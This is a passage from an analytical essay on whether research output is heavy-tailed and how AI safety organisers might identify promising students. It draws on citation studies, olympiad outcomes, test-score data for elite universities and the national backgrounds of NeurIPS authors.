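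Shockley described his account as speculation. Psychologists who study job performance still disagree about whether the effects of traits such as intelligence and personality add or multiply, and Daniel and Todd cite a 2017 meta-analysis that supports adding. Most of that evidence comes from ordinary jobs, so it may not apply to research.

Small advantages also grow when a task has many steps and a failure at any of them ruins the whole. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes the task 35% of the time. At 99% per step, the success rate is 90%. Research projects seem fairly similar, since a flawed experiment or a mistaken analysis can make the rest of the work useless. But the effect is limited because a success rate can't exceed 100%.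 It can make a reliable researcher several times as productive as a careless one, but it can't by itself explain why one competent researcher has a hundred times the citations of another.

Luck alone can produce a heavy tail, as a lottery does. Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate luck from ability by modeling each paper's citations as a random factor multiplied by a personal factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career. Luck mattered more for a single paper. Over a long career, luck largely averaged out, and differences in the personal factor were the main reason some physicists had so many more citations in total. At the 99th percentile, the personal factor was 2.9 times the median, while career citations were 7.5 times the median. Career citations were more unequal because the most cited physicists combined a high personal factor with many papers and some good luck.

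Sinatra and colleagues called the personal factor ability, but it would also include anything else that raised the citations of all of a scientist's papers, such as a famous laboratory or well-known co-authors. That makes it hard to separate ability from cumulative advantage, the tendency of success to bring further success, which the sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect in 1968. A well-known scientist attracts more readers, funding and collaborators, which help the next paper succeed. 80,000 Hours notes that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not, for instance if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations.

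In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026), Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis tried to use the shape of the tail to tell how far early winners come to dominate. They studied German fighter pilots of the Second World War, American computer scientists and biologists with research grants, American Olympic swimmers and French Olympic fencers. For the most successful part of each group, they compared a log-normal distribution with two alternatives. They expected a power law where early winners come to dominate, and a thinner-tailed distribution where one win gives little help towards the next.

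The log-normal fitted best in all five groups, and the power law failed the test of fit in every one. The power law did fit best in a few narrower periods, such as for pilots who scored their first victory in 1940, when highly trained Germans were fighting less prepared opponents. Zhukov and colleagues concluded that a log-normal tail indicates fairly open competition, in which skilled people get repeated chances and their successes accumulate.

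The study's finding that outcomes are unequal, but less so than under a power law, agrees with the physicists' citations. The claim about fairness is less secure, because cumulative advantage can also produce a log-normal if each grant raises a scientist's chances in proportion to the success they already have. The study also includes only people who had already won something. The computer scientists' records still give a useful sense of scale. The median grant winner had a total of 8, and the most successful had 79, about ten times as many.

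### What citations measure

Citation counts measure how much attention papers get from other researchers, and that attention tends to go to one paper even when several are nearly as good. The counts also depend on the method of crediting joint work, since giving every co-author full credit counts the same paper once for each co-author.

One forum commenter doubted that a funder should value scientists in proportion to their citations. The commenter argued that if the funder supported someone slightly less able than the best, the work would probably not be much worse, and the leading scientist would end up using it anyway. The review team replied that altruists care about results, and that it doesn't ultimately matter whether a difference in results comes from talent, resources or luck. That is a fair answer about what to value, but even a paper with thousands of citations has little counterfactual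 impact if another group was about to publish the same idea.

Citations are an even less direct measure of reduced risk from AI, which is what AI safety recruiters want. A paper might get hundreds of citations without any company changing how it trains its systems, while a method that one company adopts privately might get none.

### The 1,000-times claim

The 2022 guide for AI safety groups said that the most influential machine learning researchers have about 1,000 times the influence of some others, whom it didn't specify. The differences among the long-career physicists are far smaller. A physicist at the one-in-10,000 level has 25 times the median number of citations. Their citations roughly follow a log-normal distribution with a σ of about 0.87, so a physicist with 1,000 times the median would be almost eight standard deviations above it on a log scale, which in practice never happens.

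The *Nature* authors come closer to a gap of 1,000. One in 10,000 of them has 400 times the median, and if the fitted power law continued that far, about one in 37,000 would have 1,000 times. For everyone in the top 1% of a log-normal field to have at least 1,000 times the median, σ would have to be about 3, and that 1% would hold about 74% of the total.

The claim could still be true of a few individuals in machine learning. It counts *highly influential* citations, which are scarcer than ordinary ones, and many researchers may have only one or two. Someone with 2,000 would have 1,000 times as many as someone with two. The comparison group also matters, because including every student who ever co-authored a paper makes the median very low.

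The claim doesn't show how much of the field's work depends on such people. In a field of 10,000 researchers whose average output is three times the median, one person at 1,000 times the median would account for only 3.3% of the total. To judge how strongly to favour the most promising students, organisers would need to know what share of output comes from the top researchers, a figure the guide didn't give.

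### Alignment research

The datasets above cover physicists, novelists, cooks and pilots, but not alignment researchers. Applying the same methods to alignment would be difficult. The physics study required a twenty-year publication record, which would exclude most people in so young a field. The top 1% of a field of 500 people is only five people, so a single important paper could change the result.

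Daniel and Todd raise the possibility that research output is more unequal in alignment than in physics. They suggest that parts of AI safety may be like a new field without settled questions or methods, where a researcher might have to be above some threshold of ability to contribute anything at all. Most people's output would then be close to zero, and the few above the threshold would produce nearly all of the field's output. They leave this as an open question.

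The distribution of harmful work among researchers is difficult to study because counts of papers and citations can't be negative. The value of safety research can be negative, for example if a result mainly helps companies build more dangerous systems. The share of total value produced by the top researchers is then no longer a sensible measure. If three researchers contribute 10, 2 and −8 units, the total is 4 and the best of them has produced 250% of it. A recruiter would gain more by keeping the third researcher out of the field (8 units) than by finding another like the second (2 units).

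## Can future top researchers be recognised while they are students?

80,000 Hours points out that knowing past output was unequal may be of little practical use to recruiters. If the most cited scientists succeeded through luck, a recruiter can't find their successors among today's students, just as nobody can pick out promising lottery tickets when every ticket has the same chance before the draw. Recruiters therefore need students to differ in expected (ex-ante) performance, and not just in their eventual results.

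Daniel and Todd concluded that ex-ante performance is heavy-tailed in at least one field, science. Their best guess was that the same is true of much other complex work. But the review made them a little less confident that extreme ex-ante inequality is common, and they thought the usual arguments for it were often too hasty.

### How imperfect prediction reduces inequality

Suppose a recruiter has one signal for each student, such as a test score, and that it has a correlation of r with the logarithm of later output. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean that the signal is useless. If both the signal and the logarithm of output follow a bell curve, a student who is one standard deviation above average on the signal will be, on average, rσ above average on the logarithm of output. The signal misses everything else that affects output, including luck. In this model,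 those other influences vary equally at every level of the signal, so they raise everyone's expected output by the same factor. Expected outputs are therefore log-normal with a spread of rσ instead of σ, and the top fraction of students on the signal should produce this share of the total:

Φ(rσ − z)

For the top 1%, z is again about 2.33. The table gives results for the very unequal field (σ = 2) and the long-career physicists (σ of about 0.87).

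| Correlation r | Share of the top 1% on the signal, σ = 2 | The same, σ = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 7.3% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 1.9% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |

These numbers are illustrative, because neither σ nor r is known for alignment research. Even a fairly good signal can miss most of the inequality in output, but a weak one is still useful. At r = 0.3 in the more unequal field, students in the top 1% on the signal would produce about four times the average.

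Identifying the very best individuals is harder. At r = 0.5, only about 13% of students in the top 1% on the signal would also be in the top 1% for output. *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of tennis, where elite players serve very fast, but the players with the fastest recorded serves weren't the best of their time.

Uncertainty about r slightly strengthens the case for selecting. A recruiter who thinks r is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 should expect the top 1% to produce 11% of the total (the average of 4% and 18%), compared with 9% at r = 0.5. Daniel and Todd similarly think that uncertainty about whether ex-ante performance is heavy-tailed should move people towards acting as if it were, though not all the way.

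### Mathematical olympiads

The best evidence that teenage ability predicts research achievement comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaulé (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, matched all 4,710 people whose last olympiad was between 1981 and 2000 to databases of doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics. Because they started with the contestants, they avoided the usual mistake of studying only people who had already succeeded in research.

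About 22% of the contestants took a doctorate in mathematics. After controlling for country and year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, so the doctorate figure implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between score and taking a doctorate. That is substantial for a group who were all already exceptionally good at mathematics.

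Scores were proportionally more strongly linked to the rarest achievements. About 0.2% of contestants won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and scoring 11 points higher was associated with an increase of about 0.33 percentage points in the chance of winning one. Points on the hardest problems were also more predictive than points on the easy ones.

Winning a medal might itself help a career, by impressing universities or building confidence. Agarwal and Gaulé checked this by comparing contestants who narrowly won a medal with others who narrowly missed one. Gaulé (2018), an early draft of the study, concluded that the link reflected underlying talent rather than success breeding success. "Talent" here means problem-solving ability as a teenager, whether from natural gifts or from practice.

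The olympiad result may not carry over fully to AI safety. Mathematicians solve mathematical problems for a living, so the contest tests something close to their job. A good alignment researcher may also need to design experiments, write software, or notice that a popular question is the wrong one. Even within mathematics, olympiad problems differ from research problems because contestants know that a solution exists and have to find it within hours, without books or colleagues.

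### A medal compared with a university's name

Agarwal and Gaulé also found that an olympiad gold medallist with a doctorate in mathematics was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a typical graduate of the ten highest-ranked doctoral programmes in their study. These included the programmes at Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. A gold medal won as a teenager was therefore a far better predictor of a Fields Medal than the university that later awarded the doctorate.

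Gold medallists are rare, however. The comparison included 145 with doctorates, against 9,049 graduates of the top ten programmes. Since the medallists won Fields Medals at fifty times the rate of those graduates, they should have won about four for every five that the graduates won, though some winners belong to both groups. A recruiter who approached only gold medallists would find a very high proportion of talented people but would soon run out of candidates.

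A university's name is a weaker signal than an individual result because everyone on campus shares it. If a university admitted exactly the top 5% of young people on a signal with r = 0.5, in a field where σ is 2, its students would go on to produce about 5.2 times the average. The top fifth of those students on the same signal would produce 9.2 times the average and the rest 4.2 times, but an organiser who knew only the university's name could not tell the two groups apart.

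In this example, students with the same score are equally promising whichever university they attend. Real admissions offices see more than one score, so an organiser who knows a student's score may still learn something from the university's name. But these offices also admit some students because of schooling and family advantages. Consulting firms choose interviewees by alma mater, but this doesn't show how much the name adds, since a firm can use a signal for years without testing it.

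### Medallists from poorer countries

Olympiad contestants from low-income countries went on to do less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They were 15 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in the subject. Agarwal and Gaulé also report that they had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations, but these two figures are differences in logarithms, which convert to about 29% and 43%.

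The missing mathematicians were not noticeably more common in other academic fields or in industry jobs with an online profile. Agarwal and Gaulé estimate that if all contestants had published at the rate of those from rich countries, they would have produced about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations.

The study couldn't establish why contestants from poorer countries go on to do less research than equal scorers from richer ones. Some may have trained harder for the olympiad, or entered mainly to win a university place, so an equal score may not mean equal promise as a researcher. Others may have needed a well-paid job straight away, or had no good university nearby. If the main reason is lack of money or opportunity, a recruiter could make a larger difference by helping these students than by approaching a medallist already at Harvard, who would probably have gone into research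 anyway.

A recruiter at a top university would also meet fewer contestants from low-income countries. About 8% of contestants from rich countries took a doctorate at one of the ten universities, and the rate for equally high scorers from low-income countries was about three percentage points lower. Many gifted children in poor countries never get the chance to enter the Olympiad at all. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists.

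### What a scientist's first papers reveal

Scientists' own records offer another way to predict their later work. If each scientist has a stable personal factor, as in Sinatra and colleagues' model of physicists' careers, early papers contain information about later ones. Daniel and Todd report that, in a range of disciplines, past citations predict future citations and awards such as the Nobel prize.

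One or two papers are weak evidence of a scientist's personal factor. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, luck varies twice as much between papers as the personal factor does between scientists. The correlation between a scientist's average over n papers and their personal factor is then √(n/(n + 4)), which is 0.45 for one paper, 0.71 for four and 0.89 for sixteen. An employer choosing among established scientists can therefore judge them fairly well, but most first-year students have published nothing.

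Even a perfect measure of the personal factor wouldn't predict a whole career, because luck and the number of papers matter too. The physicists in the model had all stayed in research for decades, whereas someone recruiting students also has to guess who will stay.

### Do the best young performers become the best adults?

A 2025 review in *Science*, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, seems to contradict the olympiad evidence. Güllich, Barth and colleagues combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, chess players and composers. They concluded that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are mostly different people, and that in sport and chess nearly 90% are different.

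The measure makes the difference look larger than many readers would expect. It is the percentage of people in either group who were in only one of them. If two groups of 100 share 50 members, they contain 150 people, of whom 100 are in only one group, so the groups are 67% different. In sport, 18% of international-level juniors went on to compete at that level as adults, and 28% of international-level adults had competed at that level as juniors, which makes the two groups about 88% different.

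The figure can be high even when the correlation is strong. If the best juniors and the best adults were each the top 1% of the same population, and junior and adult performance had a correlation of 0.6, the two groups would still be about 90% different. Güllich and colleagues report that the odds of reaching international senior championships were 49 times as high for athletes who had reached junior ones as for other athletes. More than 70% of the senior competitors still came from those other athletes, because they made up over 99% of young athletes.

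For an organiser with time for only ten students, 49 times the odds would be an excellent reason to choose the early stars, but a funder who wanted to reach most future champions would also have to look elsewhere.

The review also used data from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running study of American children with very high test scores. Güllich and colleagues looked at which of 2,329 people in the top 1% for cognitive ability at age 12 were in the top 5% of earners by their mid-thirties. Combining this with data on high earners' childhood scores, they found a 1% overlap between the top scorers and the top earners. The overlap could not have exceeded 20%, because the group of top earners is five times as large. If childhood scores had no bearing on earnings, the overlap would have been about 0.8%.

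On that evidence, a very high test score at 12 seems a poor guide to who will be very well paid at 35. But pay is a doubtful measure of research ability, since a brilliant young academic may earn much less than an ordinary banker. Güllich and colleagues also cite several of the study's papers as evidence that, in the wider population, people who perform better early tend to achieve more later.

### How selection can reverse a correlation

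Güllich and colleagues make the stronger claim that, among people at the very top, the better adults had tended to be *worse* when young. Early in their careers, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had ranked lower for citations than 1,595 nominees who never won. Among the world's leading chess players, those who reached the top three had been weaker at 14 than those who peaked between fourth and tenth, although this comparison involved only 24 players. Güllich and colleagues advise elite programmes to look for young people who are above average but not at the top, and who have practised in several disciplines, rather than choosing the best early performers.

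Critics replied that the pattern could come from studying only people who had already succeeded. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the review was "conditioning on a collider" and pointed out that short players do well in the NBA. A collider is a variable that two or more others affect. Getting into the NBA is one, because it depends on both height and skill, so a short man who gets in must be exceptionally skilled. Height may therefore seem to matter little among NBA players, even though it matters enormously for getting into the league.

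The same thing could happen with Nobel prizes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 scientists who start their careers strongly later make a great discovery, compared with 100 of 1,000 who start slowly. A committee receives nominations for all 300 discoverers and for 400 strong starters who have long and distinguished records but no great discovery, and it gives prizes to the discoverers. A third of the winners started slowly, but none of the losing nominees did. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that early success is a handicap, even though it doubled a scientist's chance of a prize.

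This would explain why past citations can predict Nobel prizes among scientists in general, even though laureates have weaker early records than other nominees. In a passage that appears in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025), Michel Nivard made the general objection that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, but looking only at the elite reverses the relationship.

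Güllich and colleagues considered whether their results might arise because top performers differ so little from one another (restriction of range), and answered that this wouldn't produce a negative correlation. They are right about the simplest case. If researchers select people by adult performance alone, and early and adult performance follow a joint bell curve, selection weakens the correlation between the two but leaves it positive. A reversal requires a further condition, such as nominations that partly reward an early record.

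*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on expertise research, supports the critics with simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics. It shows that selection alone can make a helpful trait look useless or harmful among the elite, especially when people can reach the top in several ways. The size of the distortion depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define "elite". This doesn't prove that early specialisation is good for future scientists, and the review's evidence for varied experience may still reflect something real. But recruiters are choosing among students, most of whom will never be contenders for a Nobel prize, so the relevant correlation is the one in the wider population.

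### Evidence from AI safety programmes

AI safety programmes could test how well they judge applicants by comparing admission scores with the research those applicants later produced. Published comparisons are hard to find, even though many programmes already collect application forms, test results and interview ratings. Kairos's plan to concentrate on the most promising people in its programmes depends on these judgements being reasonably accurate.

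A programme that evaluated its selection process using only the people it admitted would probably underrate that process. If an admission score has a correlation of 0.5 with later output among all applicants, and the programme takes the top tenth, the correlation among those admitted falls to about 0.23. Staff might then drop a useful test because it seemed to predict little.

Following rejected applicants would help, but comparing them with admitted applicants could mislead, because the programme may have made the admitted applicants better researchers. It would be fairer to compare rejected applicants with one another, since none of them had the training. If those who narrowly missed a place went on to do much better research than those with the lowest scores, the scores probably measured something useful. The comparison would have to allow for some rejected applicants joining other programmes,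 since those with higher scores are more likely to get in.

University groups have less evidence of students' ability than these programmes do. An organiser may know that a student did well in an olympiad, but most students have no such record, and an organiser who talks to a student for an hour at an introductory talk could easily favour confidence over ability. A small research project would give the organiser some of the student's work to judge. A single project would be noisy evidence, like a scientist's first paper, and the organiser would learn much more from the third or fourth.

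## How much of the strongest quantitative talent attends a few universities?

An organiser who knows little about individual students has to judge them by their university. Recruiters who favour elite campuses tend to assume that very able students make up a large share of the student body there (density), and that most of the country's very able students attend these universities (count). In the United States, the first assumption is clearly right, but the second is wrong by most measures of ability. MIT probably has one of the highest densities of mathematical talent in the country, yet it enrols only 1–2% of American students with top maths scores.

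### Bergman's argument

In 2022 Aaron Bergman, a recent Georgetown graduate, argued that most students as able as those at Ivy League universities study elsewhere. Because universities publish the test scores of students who enrol but not of those they reject, anyone can look up how able a typical MIT student is, but not how likely an equally able applicant is to get in.

Bergman used his old high school's account on Naviance, software that shows past applicants' grades, test scores and admissions results. He picked out students who applied between 2018 and 2021 with at least 1560 out of 1600 on the SAT or 35 out of 36 on the ACT, the two main American admissions tests. These scores put them in roughly the top 0.5% of test-takers. Among Harvard, Princeton, Yale, MIT and Stanford, Yale had the highest acceptance rate for these applicants, at 24%.

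If the five decisions were independent, the chance of rejection everywhere would be the product of the five rejection rates, or 42%, so 58% would get at least one offer. But an applicant rejected by Yale will probably struggle to get into Stanford too. If all five universities wanted exactly the same people, only 24% would get any offer. Bergman guessed that the true figure was about 35%.

This is one high school in a fairly wealthy area, and a student all five rejected might still have gone to Columbia or Caltech. Admissions officers also see things that test scores leave out, such as research projects and contest results, so some rejected students may have been weaker candidates than their scores suggest.

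Bergman also used published score ranges. At about 50 universities, at least a quarter of students had scored 1510 or more, which was the median at Harvard and Princeton. At the University of Maryland, then ranked 59th in the country, a quarter had scored at least 1460, as had three-quarters of Harvard's students. If a university like Maryland admits 4,500 students a year, about 1,125 of them have scored that high. Harvard has nearly the same number, about 1,230 of its roughly 1,640 entrants, although its proportion is three times as high.

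### Places, density and count

Some readers thought Bergman's conclusion followed trivially from the small number of places at these universities. One suggested that at least twice as many able students apply as the universities can admit, so many must go elsewhere. Another said that Bergman had used the wrong probability, because someone choosing between two campuses needs to know how likely a student at each is to be very able, and that likelihood is much higher at the Ivies. A third replied that Bergman's figure matters for a different decision, namely how much to spend on campus groups compared with online courses or conferences that admit people from anywhere.

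A low density of talented students also matters less if those students come forward by themselves. At a large state university, a talk on the mathematics of machine learning will mostly attract students who like mathematics, so the organiser won't meet a random sample of the 40,000 people there.

Cost keeps many able students away from the famous private universities. One reader with an SAT score of 1580 chose Maryland because it offered a full scholarship. Another pointed out that the University of Texas at Austin is ten times the size of Rice, the best-known private university in the state, and costs Texans about $40,000 less. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at Austin, has written that almost every year he meets undergraduates there whom he would have been thrilled to have at MIT. Harvard, Yale, Princeton, MIT and Stanford all rejected Aaronson when he was 15, despite his perfect SAT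 score and a paper at a major computer science conference.

The top universities may have enough places for all the strongest students. In *College Admissions Doesn't Need to Be So Competitive*, Panickssery took the top 0.5% of the 3.8 million Americans who finish high school each year, which is 19,000 people. The top 20 universities have about 44,000 places for Americans. Panickssery estimated that only 12,000 of the 19,000 enrol there, including 6,500 at the ten most famous (the Ivy League, MIT and Stanford). On these figures, nearly two-thirds of these students attend a top-20 university, but most study outside the ten most famous. Students in the top 0.5% make up about 41% of American entrants at those ten and 20% at the other ten.

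These are rough estimates from published score ranges. The true number of top scorers at the top 20 universities could be below 9,500, because some of them let applicants withhold their scores. In that case, most top scorers would be outside even this larger group.

### An estimate from maths scores

Maths scores are more relevant than total scores to technical research. College Board's *2025 SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025) counts 2,004,965 SAT takers in the high school class of 2025, of whom 185,306 scored at least 700 out of 800 in maths. College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* puts a maths score of 770 at the 97th percentile of test-takers and 790 at the 99th. About 3% of test-takers, or roughly 60,000 students, therefore score 780 or more, and about 1%, or roughly 20,000, score 800.

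Because of rounding, the first number could be anywhere from 50,000 to 70,000 and the second from 10,000 to 30,000. As a check, the same method implies that 10% score 700 or more, close to the 9.2% in the College Board's count.

Of the 1,374,791 students in the class of 2024 who took the ACT, 5,281 got the maximum of 36 in maths and 11,761 got 35, which is roughly equivalent to 780 on the SAT (ACT, 2024). The class of 2025 was about the same size (ACT, 2025). Together, the two tests give about 77,000 students at the lower bar and 25,000 at the higher one. The true totals are somewhat smaller because some students took both tests.

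At MIT, 918 entrants submitted SAT scores, or 83% of the class, according to the admissions consultancy Koppelman Group. That implies a class of about 1,106. The 25th percentile of the submitted maths scores was 780 and the median was 800, so at least three-quarters of those students scored 780 or more and at least half scored the maximum of 800. If the students who submitted only ACT scores were equally strong, MIT had at least 830 entrants at the level of 780 or more and at least 550 at the level of 800.

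Harvard had 1,675 entrants in 2025, according to Harvard Gazette's *Class of 2029 yield tops 83%, with international students at 90%* (2025). College Transitions, a consultancy, reports that the middle half of their SAT maths scores ran from 730 to 790. If scores are spread evenly over that range, about a third of the class scored 780 or more. No more than a quarter can have scored 800.

| Maths score | All test-takers | MIT entrants | Harvard entrants |
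|---|---|---|---|
| SAT 780 or ACT 35, or higher | about 77,000 | at least 830 (1.1%) | about 560 (0.7%) |
| SAT 800 or ACT 36 | about 25,000 | at least 550 (2.2%) | at most 420 (1.7%) |

MIT's share of the country's high scorers roughly doubles when the cutoff score is raised, although this estimate could be well off because the percentiles are rounded. The proportion of high scorers within MIT is far more striking, since at least half of its entrants have a maths score that only about one in a hundred SAT takers achieves.

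Adding Stanford and the eight Ivy League universities to MIT still leaves out most students who score 780 or more. The ten universities enrol about 17,500 new students a year. Even if all of them had 780 or more, they would make up only 23% of the national total, or 35% on the lowest total that rounding and duplicates allow. At the higher bar, the number of places alone doesn't rule out a majority. But if top scorers make up no larger a share of students at Stanford and the other Ivies than at Harvard, the ten universities enrol fewer than a fifth of them.

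Berkeley is missing from these calculations because, as Panickssery notes, it doesn't consider test scores at all. It is a large public university, so it could well have more very able mathematicians than some of the Ivies, even if they make up a smaller share of its students.

The comparison also slightly overstates the elite universities' share for two other reasons. The College Board counts only each student's latest score, while universities often record the best. Some entrants also come from abroad, including 11% of MIT's class of 2029, according to the student newspaper The Tech (2025).

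### Missing scores and the test's ceiling

Test-optional admissions, in which applicants choose whether to submit a score, can distort these estimates badly. Harvard required no scores from students who entered in 2024. Only 54% submitted an SAT score and 19% an ACT score, so at least 27% submitted neither. The middle half of the SAT maths scores ran from 770 to 800. Harvard University's *Common Data Set 2024-2025* (2025) lists 1,641 full-time entrants that year. If all of them had scored like those who submitted SAT scores, about 960 would have had 780 or more in maths, compared with 560 a year later, when Harvard required tests again.

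Unless the two classes were very different, the usual method overstated Harvard's count by about 70%. Comparing a test-optional university with MIT, which has required scores since 2023, therefore makes the two look more alike than they are. The same bias affects large public universities that publish scores for only some of their students.

The tests also can't separate people near the top. According to College Board's *Understanding SAT Scores*, a section score is accurate only to within about 30 points, so a student who scores 800 one month might easily get 770 the next. Among the 20,000 or so who score 800, an SAT score doesn't distinguish a future professor of mathematics from a well-prepared student who makes few mistakes. The test used to be harder. Panickssery reports that nine students got a perfect total score in 1991, compared with perhaps 500 a year now.

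If MIT's share kept doubling each time the cutoff became three times as selective, MIT would have about 17% of the country's best 1,000 students. A small error in the starting figures would change this estimate a great deal, and the SAT can't show whether the doubling continues, so harder contests are a better guide.

### Contest winners

The Putnam Competition is a yearly mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and most contestants solve very few of its twelve problems. In 2023, MIT students took all five of the top places, and MIT's team came first. This is extreme concentration, even allowing for the small number of winners. Some of MIT's success may come from training and from working alongside other strong contestants, since students enter the Putnam after choosing a university. But MIT also attracts many students who were already winning contests at school.

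One of Bergman's critics made a similar point about younger contestants. Of the roughly 40 people the critic knew who had attended olympiad training camps or reached the finals of research contests, all but one or two were at top-ten universities. People who know each other often have similar backgrounds, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the Putnam results.

The same critic guessed that 5,000 to 10,000 American undergraduates are nationally outstanding at something academic. The Ivy League, MIT and Stanford have roughly 70,000 undergraduates. Even if every outstanding student attended one of these universities, they would make up only 7% to 14% of the undergraduates there, and an organiser would still have to work out which students they were.

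Older olympiad contestants were much more spread out by the time they reached graduate school. Agarwal and Gaulé's figures imply that the ten highest-ranked programmes trained little more than a third of the contestants from rich countries who became mathematicians, if contestants from those countries were at least as likely as others to take a doctorate in mathematics. But these contestants left school decades ago, and some of the strongest may have preferred a leading university in their own country.

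Concentration at a few elite American universities is again lower among winners of prizes open to the whole world. One reader of Bergman's argument checked the undergraduate degrees of the 22 Fields medallists since 2002. One had studied at Harvard and the other 21 outside the United States. A second reader looked at 32 recent winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Six had been undergraduates at a top-ten American university, three at Oxford or Cambridge, and 16 at other American universities. Many of the Turing winners were students decades ago, so their degrees are a poor guide to where the best eighteen-year-olds go now.

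Among American students who are good at contests, the higher the bar, the more concentrated they do seem to be at a few universities, especially MIT. That is a good argument for a strong group at MIT, but a much weaker one for treating a dozen prestigious universities as equivalent, since Harvard's entrants have noticeably lower maths scores than MIT's, and Putnam results differ even more between universities.

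### Britain

According to Panickssery, about 700,000 students finish secondary school in Britain each year, and Oxford and Cambridge together admit about 7,000 undergraduates. About 20% of Oxford's undergraduates and 25% of Cambridge's come from abroad, which leaves roughly 5,400 places for British students, or 0.8% of school-leavers. The Ivy League, MIT and Stanford together take about 0.4% of American school-leavers. Oxford and Cambridge can therefore enrol a larger share of their country's able students than these ten American universities, and an organiser needs to visit only two cities to reach them.

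British students also apply for a particular subject, and many subjects have their own entrance exam. An Oxford mathematics student has usually done well on hard mathematics problems, whereas a Harvard student may have got in for something else. An AI safety group can therefore learn more about a student from their course than from their university.

Students can't apply to both Oxford and Cambridge in the same year, so someone who narrowly misses a place at one has to go elsewhere. For a mathematician, that often means Imperial College London or Warwick. CEA's list included the London School of Economics but neither of these, though a recruiter looking for a high concentration of strong mathematicians might reasonably prefer either one to LSE.

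### China, India and France

In countries where a ranked exam decides who gets a place, the best performers tend to concentrate in a few universities. In India, candidates for the Indian Institutes of Technology choose in order of rank, and in recent years most of the top hundred have chosen IIT Bombay. In China, Tsinghua and Peking University take most of the highest scorers in each province. In France, applicants to the most selective science schools spend two or three years in preparatory classes before sitting competitive exams. The École normale supérieure in Paris, which admits a few dozen mathematicians a year this way, has educated most of France's Fields medallists.

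These universities probably concentrate mathematical talent more than Harvard or Stanford do, because donors, sport and personal essays have little or no influence on who gets in. None of these universities was on either of CEA's lists.

Top exam scorers can be concentrated at a few universities even if research talent is not. One reader thought the Chinese and Indian exams distinguish the very best students better than the SAT does, but worried that they test knowledge more than raw ability and reward mastery of established methods. Others pointed out that such exams encourage years of cramming.

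## Where did leading AI and alignment researchers study?

Test scores show where able students enrol, but most of those students never go into AI, so researchers' own degrees are more direct evidence. In the latest count of leading researchers across machine learning, half took their first degree in China.

### Machine learning worldwide

The think tank MacroPolo started its Global AI Talent Tracker in 2020. It took papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and looked up where their authors had studied and where they worked. For the 2022 conference it used a random sample of 186 papers with 867 authors, and *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7%.

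MacroPolo calls these authors "top-tier", meaning roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, because NeurIPS accepts between a fifth and a quarter of papers. But an acceptance rate for papers doesn't show how researchers rank, because someone who coauthors ten papers a year is far more likely to be in the sample than someone who writes one, and researchers whose employers don't let them publish can't be in it at all. MacroPolo also studied a narrower group that it treats as the top 2%, the 955 researchers whose papers NeurIPS picked for oral presentation in 2022.

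MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they come from. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) gives the 2019 shares as 29% for China, 20% for the United States and 17% for Europe. By 2022 China's share had reached 47%, according to the tracker. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* reports an American share of about 18%.

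The two countries were much closer in the narrower group, where MIT Technology Review (2024) put China at 26% and the United States at 28% in 2022. China had a tenth of this group in 2019. NeurIPS chose about 0.5% of submissions for oral presentation in 2019 and 1.8% in 2022, so some of China's rise may be due to less selective criteria.

The newest figures, for the 2025 conference, appear in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which repeats data cited by The Economist. Half of the presenting researchers had begun their careers in China. Nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities were Chinese, with Tsinghua first. The ranking is by count, so it favours large universities.

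Chinese researchers also come from a wider range of universities than one might expect from the exam rankings. MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) estimated that the number of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees had grown from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later. Most had once come from a handful of universities such as Tsinghua and Peking, but by 2019 they were also coming from Nanjing, Wuhan, Dalian University of Technology and many others. Tsinghua and Peking may still take most of the top exam scorers, but a recruiter who visited only those two would have missed much of this growth.

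### First degrees and doctorates

An undergraduate group could have met a researcher at the university where they took their first degree. A group that welcomed graduate students could also have met them where they did their doctorate and trained as a researcher. The two universities are often in different countries. For example, Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot, was an undergraduate at Tsinghua and took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

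Among the top-tier researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 31% had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. American undergraduate groups could therefore have reached fewer than a third of these researchers. Groups for doctoral students could have reached many more, though the tracker's published figures don't show how many of those who were undergraduates elsewhere earned American doctorates.

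Recruiting foreign graduate students makes more sense if they stay. Sheehan, who had worked on the original tracker, and Zhuang followed up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

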